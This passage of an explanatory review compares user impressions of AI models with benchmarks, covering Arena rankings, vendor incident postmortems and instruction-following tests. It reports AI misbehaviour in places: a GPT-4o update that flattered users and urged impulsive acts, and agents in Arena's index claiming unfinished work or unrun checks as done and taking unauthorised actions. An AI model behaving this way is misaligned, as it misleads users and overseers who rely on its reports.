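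In another test, Chen and colleagues found that 17 of the 18 fixed models with the most votes had significantly more rejections over time. When they subtracted the monthly change in pairs without a given model, the average rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. This is good evidence that the models did not each decline for separate reasons. But harder prompts would affect all the models at once, just as pickier voters would, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

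The votes can't show whether people wanted better answers or had become better at noticing faults. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people use either stronger or weaker AI for a while and then rate the same saved answers to the same prompts.

On present evidence, rising standards most likely explain most of the change, at least among people interested enough to visit Arena in 2023 and 2024. Goedecke attributes the feeling that progress has stalled to judges who can no longer follow the models, but rising standards could produce the same feeling in people who can. A user who remembers being delighted by last year's model and is only satisfied with this year's has therefore learned little about which is better. They would learn more by comparing the two models' answers side by side.

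### The case for voting, and what voters miss

Two of the main arguments for Arena are that it compares models side by side and that it hides their names, which matters given how much a description of a model affected people's ratings in Morabito's experiment. Visitors also write new prompts every day, so companies can't memorise the questions in advance. Voters judge answers to their own prompts, so they know what they wanted. Even Singh and colleagues credit Arena with covering open-ended uses that multiple-choice tests had missed.

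The large number of votes averages out differences in taste and makes it possible to rank models separately for coding, law or medicine. But it doesn't make the prompts demanding. Arena classed only 5.5% of its prompts as expert-level when it sorted them in November 2025. The number of votes also doesn't correct for false beliefs that most voters share.

Arena examined this problem in July 2026 by taking a random sample of votes, splitting the answers into separate factual claims and having AI agents search the web to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. The answer whose claims had the higher average likelihood won a second contest, on factual accuracy. Arena checked more than two million claims this way and judged 87% of those in its main text ranking to be true.

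Popularity and accuracy had only a weak positive correlation. People generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate. Arena points out that a long answer full of facts can look thorough and win the vote even though some of the facts are wrong. Accuracy can't replace the vote either, because a refusal contains no errors but helps nobody. Arena offers an optional ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%. This ranking relies on AI fact-checkers, which can make mistakes, and it covers only claims that they can check on the web, which would exclude a lender's name in a private loan agreement.

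In June 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that doesn't use side-by-side votes. It covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out a job over many steps by running commands, searching the web and writing files. Arena (2026) assigns a model at random to each session without telling the user which one it is, then compares what happens in that model's sessions with the average for all models. Because the assignment is random, a model can't do well merely by attracting people with easier tasks.

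The ranking now combines four measures with equal weight, according to Arena's help page:

- task completion, or how often users confirm that the job is done
- whether users' messages contain more praise or more complaints
- steerability, or how well the model responds to corrections
- how reliably it runs commands on a computer

These sessions are much closer to multi-part prompts than a request for a birthday poem is. In one week, about 32% of them had at least 128,000 tokens of input in the final turn, and in most opening messages, users assigned a whole job instead of asking for advice.

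Arena has had to correct two of its new measures. Steerability at first counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the definition to include every turn it could judge. Two weeks later it changed the measure for computer commands, which had also given no credit for flawless work, and many models' scores shifted.

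Task completion is also a user's impression. Users judge a single answer without another to compare it with, and judgements of this kind became harsher in Chen's data. Random assignment reduces the problem because models tested in the same weeks face the same standards, but completion rates from June and November may not be comparable.

Arena found that when an opening request has several parts, agents usually cover them all, and the typical failure is to leave one unfinished. More rarely, the agent presents the unfinished work as complete. A press officer who didn't notice would click approve, and Arena would count the session as a success. In October 2026, Arena added a separate index of such false claims and of actions that users had not authorised. It covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions, and even some of the best models claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

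## Cases where users saw what the tests missed, and the reverse

Companies test each new version of a model before release, and then millions of people use it for their own work. When users' opinion of a version differs from the test results, the company sometimes investigates and publishes what it found. These accounts give outsiders a rare chance to compare users' impressions with a known fault.

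### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company made before the release. The offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts and no live users, covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the model. These users seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe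 check", and some of them thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of that feeling alone. It released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision. The good offline results gave no information about sycophancy, because none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked it.

The users' approval was misleading partly because of how OpenAI had trained the model. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then used the same kind of rating to measure success. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will probably earn them in a test too, however it does so, so the test was not an independent check on the training. In its first statement,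 *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who gives a thumbs-up after being told that their anger is justified may later regret acting on it.

The experienced testers were right to be uneasy, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, even though OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates. If they had thought something was slightly off every time, their unease about this one would not have been a useful warning.

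OpenAI promised to let such concerns block a release even when user ratings are good, and to add tests for sycophancy. The tests are probably the more dependable remedy, because the company can run them on every later update and the results won't depend on who feels uneasy. Lampa also recommends following up a hunch with a fixed test.

### Faults in Claude that the tests did not show

In early August 2025, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones at first, and it opened an investigation only in late August, after they had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate bugs in the systems that run the models:

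- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- A change on the same day triggered an error that sometimes removed the likeliest next word from the model's options. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

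Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and a release to a small group. Its tests missed the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic blames this partly on noisy tests and partly on Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes.

At first, the wrong-server bug affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Suppose a model normally passes 80% of a test but fails whenever a request goes to the wrong server. Its score would drop to 79.4%, and by Miller's formula, detecting that drop would take about 62,000 prompts for each version. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed requests, and two days later the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. About 180 prompts would have been enough to detect this, but only if they had gone through the same servers as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised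 to run tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

Users were better placed than the tests to notice the errors. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Users also don't need a large sample to know that something is wrong when they find Thai letters in the middle of an English caption.

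But at first the complaints did little to help Anthropic find the cause. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked random and contradictory. When reports rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change it had just made. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Later, after Anthropic had found the word-selection error in one model, users' more specific descriptions of problems with another, Opus 3, matched the error closely enough that Anthropic undid the change there too.

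### The same complaint in 2026

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained again. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that many developers found Claude worse at following instructions and more likely to take shortcuts and to make mistakes in complex work. Many people speculated that Anthropic was short of computing power and had weakened the model to save some, but Anthropic denied this.

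Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes in the product:

| Change | In effect | What Anthropic's checks had found |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower quality, much faster answers |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing, despite code reviews, automated tests and use by staff |
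| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | Nothing at first, then a 3% drop on one test in a broader set |

Anthropic knew that reducing the model's reasoning would lower quality slightly and thought the extra speed was worth it, but users told the company they would rather wait for better answers. The tests had not failed in this case. Tests can measure both speed and quality, but people still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

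The deletion bug is a better example of users noticing what a company had missed. It affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour, after which Claude gradually lost track of the reasons for its actions. Anthropic's staff also used Claude Code, but their impressions didn't reveal the bug at first. Many of them had a different version from the public one, and even when they tested the public version, an unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version its customers use.

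Anthropic added the instruction to write shorter replies two days after Nolan's article appeared, so it can't explain the complaints in the article. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, it used a wider range of tests and removed lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did. If a company's tests show no decline, it may have chosen the wrong tests.

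Some users tried to measure the decline themselves. According to VentureBeat, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions. She found that Claude was reading less code before editing it and stopping too early more often. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed her conclusion that the model was reasoning less, saying a change to the display had hidden some of its reasoning from the records. But he also said two changes to the default settings had probably affected what users saw. Her counts of what Claude did are stronger evidence than her estimate of how much it reasoned.

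A more widely shared measurement came from BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of how often models make things up. It announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and from second place to tenth, and called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model. The software researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the tasks that both runs included, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. Claude Code had in fact become worse, but BridgeMind's figures were very weak evidence of it.

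### Complaints without one large fault

Users can also be dissatisfied when a company finds no single fault that explains it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Complaints had increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model in September 2025, although neither OpenAI's main product statistics nor its staff's own use showed a problem. OpenAI assigned a team to look for causes full-time for a week, moved all its staff to the same setup as its customers, and made it possible to trace a reported conversation to the machine that had handled it.

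The team found several small faults but no large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug that could make the model switch to another language mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When Codex had trouble editing a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which was risky if something interrupted the process halfway.

Part of the change came from how people were using Codex. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, Codex has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. This was happening in more sessions than before, and OpenAI confirmed in tests that performance got worse with each summary. Users were also connecting more outside tools. Someone whose conversations had grown longer could therefore get worse results from an unchanged model, and would naturally say that the model had got worse.

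Users were partly wrong about speed. Many said tasks were taking much longer, but OpenAI's records showed response times had improved overall. In a few of the reported sessions, the model had been retrying tasks and waiting longer each time, so those users may have been right about their own sessions.

In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch describes finding another fault in January 2026 that OpenAI's team had missed. The fault was in a version of Codex from 1 October 2025. It was already there during the investigation and went uncorrected for about three months. The user reported it with a diagnosis, steps to reproduce it and measurements, and OpenAI soon fixed it.

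In the Claude and Codex cases, users were right that something was wrong, but a general sense of decline seldom revealed the cause. The most useful reports contained details others could check. Anthropic credited people who had used its feedback command or posted specific examples engineers could reproduce for its 2026 fixes. If the museum's press officer thinks a model has become careless, the most useful step is to save last month's prompt and answer and run the prompt again several times.

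Rising expectations, the most likely reason Arena's voters became harsher, may also explain such complaints. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned this explanation at the time. Claude did turn out to have real faults, but rising expectations could still have made the complaints more numerous or angrier.

### GPT-5's poor reception

Users of Claude and Codex were comparing each product with how it had worked a few weeks earlier. On the day a new model comes out, users have no experience with it, and their first reactions may have little to do with its ability.

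OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Goldman reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025) that people missed the older models GPT-5 had replaced, some of which had served them as therapists or friends. OpenAI soon let paying users return to GPT-4o. Expectations had also been high. Axios noted in *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) that GPT-5 had taken longer than OpenAI promised, while the company's leaders kept making grander claims about what AI would do.

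ChatGPT's "autoswitcher", which decided which model should answer each request, also stopped working for part of launch day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). People who tried it that day may have correctly noticed that the answers were poor but mistakenly blamed the new model.

Goedecke writes that GPT-5 and its GPT-5-Codex version turned out within three months to be very good at agentic work. Goedecke found GPT-5-Codex slower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but more often right on hard problems, and thinks the two GPT-5 models ended Anthropic's monopoly on models for agentic programming.

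It is less clear that users' first impressions of GPT-5 were wrong about the same thing. Goedecke's favourite, GPT-5-Codex, came out more than five weeks after the launch, so early users could not have judged it. Many of them also cared about conversation, and a model can get worse at that while getting better at programming. Axios was already describing coding as GPT-5's greatest strength five days after the release, so not everyone took months to notice the improvement.

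Goedecke's later verdict is also an impression, though one based on much more use. Other users of the same tools disagreed. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that Codex had been good before its full release but had become "almost unusable even for the smallest tasks" with GPT-5. Neither Goedecke nor this user ran a controlled comparison, and they may have had different projects, settings or faults. The episode is good evidence that launch-week opinion is a poor way to rank models, but it doesn't show exactly how good GPT-5 was.

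### Which incidents become known

These cases make users look more perceptive than they probably are. If a company's tests catch a fault before release, the company fixes it and there is usually no public incident, so a fault that reaches users has nearly always passed the tests. A collection of such faults will contain many that users noticed and tests missed, even if tests catch the great majority of all faults.

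False alarms are also easy to overlook. Companies seldom publish long reports about investigations that found nothing, and they don't investigate most complaints. The Codex investigation is the closest to an exception here, but it still found several small faults. Without knowing how often users complain about products that are working normally, nobody can say how likely a new wave of complaints is to be justified.

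Even when there is a fault, it may not have caused a particular complaint. When people began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, the only known bug affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Because the bug tended to affect the same conversations repeatedly, some of the complaints were probably about it. Others may have come from people who had a bad day with Claude and would have complained without the bug.

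The information also comes mainly from the companies, which have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. A secret decision to save computing power would have embarrassed Anthropic more than a bug would. The company admitted several mistakes, and its account fits the dates and the technical details, but outsiders can't inspect the servers. OpenAI likewise chose which of its testers' comments to describe.

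For these reasons, the incidents can show that users sometimes notice real problems that good tests miss, but not how often. They do support investigating when complaints suddenly increase. This relies on impressions much less than choosing a model by them does, and an unnecessary investigation only wastes some time.

### Personal prompts and personal criteria

A more systematic argument for judging models by impression is that benchmarks don't measure everything users want. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% of respondents said they had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked what benchmarks fail to measure, they most often chose how well a model fits their style and way of working.

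That answer doesn't show whether the users or the benchmark was right. A person could feel this difference because the benchmark left something out, or because a confident tone or a famous name influenced them. The question also asked whether this had ever happened, so someone who had tried twenty models could say yes if just one had surprised them.

The 40 public comparisons the researchers collected are better evidence of how people test models than of how well they do it. The researchers found them on YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, partly by searching for words such as "feels" and "vibes". They chose reports that named a model, described at least one specific test and gave a subjective judgement. The collection shows many ways people vary their tests, including how much background they supply and how strict their instructions are, but it can't show how common each one is.

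Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether such choices can change which model does better. They wrote descriptions of four users, ranging from a beginner who wants clear explanations to an advanced developer who wants short, efficient solutions. A language model adapted 100 problems from each of two coding benchmarks to each user, for example by adding a request for simple code.

Any change in wording can affect a model's answer, so the researchers also made control versions that rephrased the problem or added a neutral line such as "Perform the following task:", but contained nothing about the user. If the control versions had changed which model was preferred as much as the personalised ones did, the personal details would not have been the reason.

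Models judged the answers in place of the users. For each pair of answers, they used a description of the user to judge which was better for that person on seven qualities, including clarity, tone and fit with the user's work. A correct answer always beat an incorrect one. If both were correct or both were incorrect, these judgements decided the winner, with more weight on the qualities that mattered most to that user.

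In the comparison of GPT-5.1 with the older GPT-4o on the HumanEval problems, these are the shares that GPT-5.1 won when the judges represented the beginner:

| Original problems | Control versions | Personalised versions |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 11% | 90% |

The personalised versions reversed the result, while the control versions made almost no difference. The judges' criteria mattered just as much. On the same original problems, GPT-5.1 won 92% when the judges represented the advanced developer and 13% when they represented the beginner.

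The researchers attribute this to GPT-5.1's tendency to answer briefly and go straight to the solution. That suits an expert, but a beginner may prefer a model that explains more without being asked. Once the prompt asked for what the beginner wanted, GPT-5.1 usually won. So a user who always types short requests could reasonably choose a different model from one who describes their needs in detail.

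Longer prompts alone don't seem to explain the change. In a smaller experiment, the researchers added only one to three words, changing "a function" to "a simple function" for the beginner. GPT-5.1's share of wins against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, rose from 3% to 16%. With full personalisation it was 77%.

These reversals mostly reflect which correct answer someone would prefer. When the researchers recalculated the results on the other benchmark, counting every problem that both models had solved as a tie, about 93% of the original comparisons between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o became ties. The benchmark correctly showed that both models could solve these problems, but it couldn't help a user choose between the models.

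Real beginners might not make the same choices. GPT-5.1 was also one of the judges. When the researchers removed judges that were also competing, most results hardly changed, but at least one reversed. With personalised prompts for the advanced developer, GPT-5.1's share of wins against GPT-OSS-20B fell from 58% to 40%.

The researchers also asked six graduate students to judge some of the answers on behalf of the beginner and the advanced developer. On the original problems, the students agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the model judges 89% of the time. On the personalised ones, they agreed with each other only 40% of the time and with the model judges half the time, while the model judges always agreed among themselves. The researchers call this result inconclusive, since it is based on only eight personalised comparisons, which they had picked partly because the model judges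 agreed on them.

The students said the work was exhausting. Personalised prompts contained more requirements and usually led to longer answers, and some students admitted skimming the longest ones. They also found it hard to tell whether an answer had met a technical request they didn't fully understand.

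## Controlled tests of prompts with many instructions

Many researchers test models on requirements simple enough for a program to check, because a program, unlike a person who may tire, checks the fiftieth requirement as reliably as the first. They can then write prompts with ten or even hundreds of instructions and count how many the model follows.

### Rules that a program can check

IFEval, the best-known test of this kind, came out in 2023 and has 541 prompts and 25 types of rule, mostly about format. One prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep, and a program counts the words. An answer passes only if it follows every rule in its prompt, but no prompt has more than three rules. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the prompts, which leaves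 little room to tell the best models apart.

The program doesn't check whether the blog post contains any useful advice about sleep. Zhou and Shbita (2026) showed how much this matters in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* by scoring a fake model that gives the same meaningless answer, such as "AAA", to every prompt. It got 17.55 out of 100, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, a real but very old model. Such an answer earns points because it can't exceed a length limit or use a forbidden word.

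### The same task with more and more instructions

IFEval also can't show what happens as instructions accumulate, because its prompts with three instructions set different tasks from its prompts with one. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) took 216 of IFEval's writing tasks and gave each one between one and ten instructions. They left out types of instruction that models rarely followed even when given alone, and never combined two that conflicted.

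One prompt asked for a blog post about sleep and gave five instructions: include exactly two bullet points, use the letter "m" at least six times, include at least two placeholders in square brackets, write at least 400 words, and avoid the words "reason" and "review". GPT-4o's answer failed because it had at least four bullet points.

The table gives the share of answers that followed every instruction, and in the last column the share of individual instructions followed when there were ten:

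| Model | 1 instruction | 5 instructions | 10 instructions | Each of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 57% | 21% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 71% | 38% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 72% | 48% | 93% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 100% | 90% | 78% | 98% |

Multiplying the success rates for individual instructions accounts for most of the fall. If GPT-4o follows each of ten instructions 85% of the time, the product rule predicts that it will follow all ten in 20% of answers, and the measured figure is 21%. But adding instructions also made each one harder to follow. GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time when it was given alone, and multiplying that rate would have predicted that it would follow all ten in 54% of answers.

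Harada and colleagues compared several methods of predicting how a model will handle a new combination of instructions, testing them on tasks and combinations kept out of the data used for fitting. For ten instructions, multiplying the success rates of instructions tested alone gave an average error of 34 percentage points. Using success rates from prompts that also had ten instructions reduced the average error to 2 points. A simple statistical curve based only on the number of instructions did equally well.

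Predicting beyond the tested range was harder. A curve fitted to prompts with up to nine instructions was off by 3 points on average when predicting the result for ten, but one fitted to prompts with up to five was off by 15. Someone who plans to use forty constraints therefore can't learn much from a test with five. The good predictions also involved the same 15 types of instruction, so they don't show that the curve would work for other types, such as a rule about tone.

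IFEval scores did not predict these results well. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B all scored between 84% and 86% on IFEval. With ten instructions, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o gave a complete answer about a fifth of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B did so 2% of the time.

In a second test, models wrote short Python programs under up to six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept every line within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when all six applied. Its complete success rate was 1%, compared with 68% for GPT-4o, although Claude had done much better than GPT-4o on the writing tasks.

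A clash between two rules could explain most of Claude's failures. Suppose a model always breaks the line limit when one particular other rule is present, but follows everything else. If the rules were chosen at random, it would follow every rule in 60% of prompts with four rules, 33% with five and none with six. Claude did so in 48%, 29% and 1%. The other rule may be the one requiring a copyright licence in each file, since licences contain long sentences. GPT-4o's results show that a model can follow all six rules, so a tester who saw only Claude's score might wrongly blame the number of rules.

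### Hundreds of instructions

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called IFScale. Each of 20 models was asked to write a business report while following between 10 and 500 instructions, and each instruction was to include a particular word. The score is the share of those words that appear in the report. With 500 instructions, the best model included 68% of the words.

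*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews IFScale and many other tests. On IFScale, some reasoning models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made almost no mistakes up to a certain number of instructions and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. With 150 to 200 instructions, models missed instructions near the end of the list noticeably more often than those near the beginning. With the highest numbers of instructions, position made little difference.

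These results are already out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* repeats the test with models from 2026. Three of the older models, rerun for comparison, began to ignore instructions once there were more than about 100. The tenfold improvement in the title presumably refers to how many instructions a model can handle before it starts to miss some, since the share of instructions followed couldn't rise tenfold from the 68% that the best model had already reached. Arize sells software for testing AI applications, but the task is simple enough for others to repeat.

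Including a word is about the easiest instruction to follow. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment by Eliav with more varied rules, which a program could also check. With 80 rules, each of the five models almost never followed them all, however Eliav formatted the list and wherever it appeared in the prompt. Models could get this result while still following most of the rules, since a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would give a perfect answer to only about 2% of such prompts.

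Kutomanov objects that most of these tests don't separate the number of instructions from their difficulty. A prompt with twenty rules may be harder than one with ten because it has more rules, or because some of the extra ones are difficult. Kutomanov's own test uses rules of a single kind, each telling the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 such rules, or about half as many when every word needed replacing. This test isolates the effect of number better than the others, but people don't need a model for this task, and the result may not carry over to a style guide.

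### Several tasks in one prompt

All the tests so far give the model one task with many constraints. The museum request contains four tasks, each with its own constraints. A model can fail such a request in additional ways, such as skipping a task or applying the captions' word limit to the press release.

Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EIFBENCH*, built 1,000 prompts of this sort, each averaging eight tasks and 74 constraints. They started from existing texts, real conversations between two people, and invented conversations among several. Language models added the tasks and constraints, then three specialists removed or fixed any that were redundant, ambiguous or impossible. A prompt might supply a conversation and ask the model to identify each speaker's mood, extract the names, continue the dialogue and write a headline, with about nine constraints on each task. Some tasks depend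 on the result of an earlier one or apply only under certain conditions.

GPT-4o judged whether each answer met each constraint. DeepSeek-R1 did best on the two-person conversations, meeting 79% of individual constraints and completing 35% of tasks without a mistake. The best models on the other two types of material completed 25% and 33% of tasks without a mistake.

Almost no answer met every constraint. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each did so on two of the 450 two-person prompts (0.44%), GPT-4o did so on one, and the other models did so on none.

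This last result is weaker evidence about the models than it seems. The prompts have 73 constraints on average, so a judge that wrongly failed 5% of met constraints would pass a perfect answer only about 2% of the time. GPT-4o's verdicts had a kappa of about 0.74 with those of human experts, which is good agreement but still allows for many mistakes. The share of tasks completed is more informative, because each task has only about nine constraints.

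Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks within a prompt depend on each other less than they could, and that most of the prompts are in Chinese. EIFBENCH shows that models from early 2025 could meet most constraints in a crowded prompt and still get most of the tasks wrong, but it doesn't show how today's models would do.

### Hidden steps and hospital notes

In *CCR-Bench*, Xue, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that counting constraints is the wrong way to measure difficulty, because the hard part of a real request is often how its requirements fit together. Their benchmark has only 174 items. In 64 of them, demands on content and format are closely connected. Another 70 require the model to carry out a procedure, such as booking a flight, using software tools in the right order. The other 40 come from the records of a real medical service.

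In one medical item, the model receives a conversation between a hospital's robot assistant and a patient recovering from thyroid surgery, and must write a ward-round note with four fields: what the patient reports, the examination, the assessment and the plan. The model must not copy the patient's background information or add anything that nobody said, and must write "none" if the conversation contains no assessment or plan. In the expert's note, the patient feels fairly well but nervous, wants fruit and would like to move around more, and the other three fields contain "none". Gemini 2.5 Pro drew conclusions beyond the conversation, and o3-mini copied background information.

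The checklist catches a serious mistake in the models' notes that someone judging by impression could easily reward, because a note with a full treatment plan looks more thorough than one with three empty fields.

Programs scored the procedures, while a model judge and fixed rules together scored the other two parts. These are the best results for complete success:

| Part of the benchmark | Items | Best model | Complete success |
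|---|---|---|---|
| Content and format | 64 | o3-mini | 17% |
| Procedures | 70 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% |
| Medical cases | 40 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% |

With 40 items, the margin of error on the medical score is about 15 percentage points either way.

The content-and-format score seems to depend mostly on word limits, which models met only 6% to 30% of the time, far less often than any other kind of constraint. Gemini 2.5 Pro met about 95% of the constraints on content and reasoning but only 6% of the word limits, and its complete success rate was also 6%. That score greatly understates how useful Gemini is to someone who can shorten a text by hand.

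In the procedures, models did worse when the instructions left a necessary step unstated or when one procedure was hidden inside another. The press officer's request has steps like these. The model has to compare each loan agreement with the spreadsheet to list the conflicting dates, but nobody tells it to. Only 14 items had an unstated step and 19 a hidden procedure, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

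### Constraints that arrive during a conversation

Real users also add requirements as they go. In *ComplexIF*, the first constraint comes with the opening request and others follow, over four to ten messages from the user. The model being tested writes only the last reply, which must meet every constraint so far. To build a conversation, the researchers took a real request, removed its format rules and had one language model play the user while another answered. They then added new constraints to the user's messages.

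Each task in the benchmark's first part has one to three exact rules that programs check, such as using each of several keywords a given number of times. Tasks in the second part are graded by rubrics with a median of six items, such as keeping up the persona of a tour guide. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the first part, meeting every constraint in 48.4% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the second with 76.5%.

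Across all 14 models, the average pass rate on the first part fell from 33% with one constraint to 21% with two and 13% with three. Most of the difficulty was therefore already present with a single constraint. These rules are unusually awkward, for example requiring a keyword at an exact position in the text. The second part's items are much closer to what users ask for, and models met 91% of them individually, but the pass rate still fell from 76% for tasks with one to three items to 28% for tasks with 15 to 20.

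Adding constraints did not clearly make each one harder to meet, whereas it did in Harada's experiment. The prompts had at most three constraints, which may have been too few to interfere with one another.

Models also followed constraints from the first message as often as those from the last, regardless of the conversation's length. But ten messages is a short conversation. Kutomanov describes another benchmark, SEQUOR, with 50-turn conversations, in which models followed even a single constraint more than 11% less often at the end than at the beginning.

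ComplexIF keeps only tasks that a strong model solved within eight attempts, so it leaves out the tasks that would show what that model can't do. It can still show that the model is unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 was the filter model for the whole second part of the benchmark, and it failed almost a quarter of those tasks when it had to answer them again.

The filter also makes it harder to compare models. Opus 4.6 leads on the part made up of tasks it had already solved, but those tasks weren't selected based on whether the other models had solved them. Opus 4.6 was also one of the three judges. The filtering was fairer in the first part, because GPT-5.4 filtered most of it and was not among the models tested.

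Before the researchers rebalanced the first part, most of the tasks that passed the filter had a single constraint, probably because the filter most often removed tasks that combined constraints. If so, the fall from 33% to 13% understates how much harder extra constraints make an ordinary prompt. People could examine a sample of the rejected tasks to find out how many a good writer could have done.

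### Changing the wording

A score from one version of a prompt may not apply to the next version. Zhou and Shbita write that rephrasing a prompt or reordering its instructions can lower IFEval scores by up to 61.8%. The figure comes from Dong and colleagues, but their experiment supports a weaker claim.

Dong's team wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Three reworded it, three added a harmless extra instruction, and three changed the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model got credit for a prompt only if it passed the original and all nine variants. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, passed 58.0% of the originals but only 22.2% of the complete sets, a relative fall of 61.8%. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, a relative fall of 18.3%, the smallest among the 46 models.

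A model that passed 95.9% of prompts of every kind would pass all ten only 66% of the time, by the product rule. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that the average reworded prompt got a worse answer.

Rewording also reduced performance less than the other changes did. GPT-5 passed the original and all three reworded versions 90.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the versions with an extra instruction. For the tiny model, the figures were 41.4% and 33.3%. None of the variants specifically tested reordering, but other work that Kutomanov reviews found that a model's success with an instruction depends on where the instruction appears in the list. GPT-4 tended to do better on earlier instructions, while some smaller models did better on later ones.

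The experiment still gives good reason to distrust results from a single version of a prompt. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original IFEval but seventh when it had to pass every variant. In a separate trial with another small model, raising a word limit from 600 to 610 turned many passes into failures. A press officer and a colleague who test different wordings of the museum request could pick different models.

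### What real prompts still have that the tests lack

The claim that existing tests don't measure multi-part prompts well was much stronger when IFEval was the standard test and its prompts had at most three rules. Researchers have since built tests with hundreds of instructions, several tasks at once, hidden steps, and requirements that change during a conversation. These tests all show that models can follow nearly every instruction but seldom follow all of them. This finding is useful even if no benchmark resembles the museum's request.

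But the tests mostly cover these difficulties separately. IFScale has 500 instructions but only one task, while ComplexIF has conversations but at most 20 constraints. *AGENTIF* (2025) is closer to real use because it takes its instructions from real AI agents. These instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and according to Kutomanov, even the best model followed fewer than 30% of them completely. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting long instructions into smaller tasks, but Zhou and Shbita cite evidence from another benchmark that splitting a prompt can make models follow it less well.

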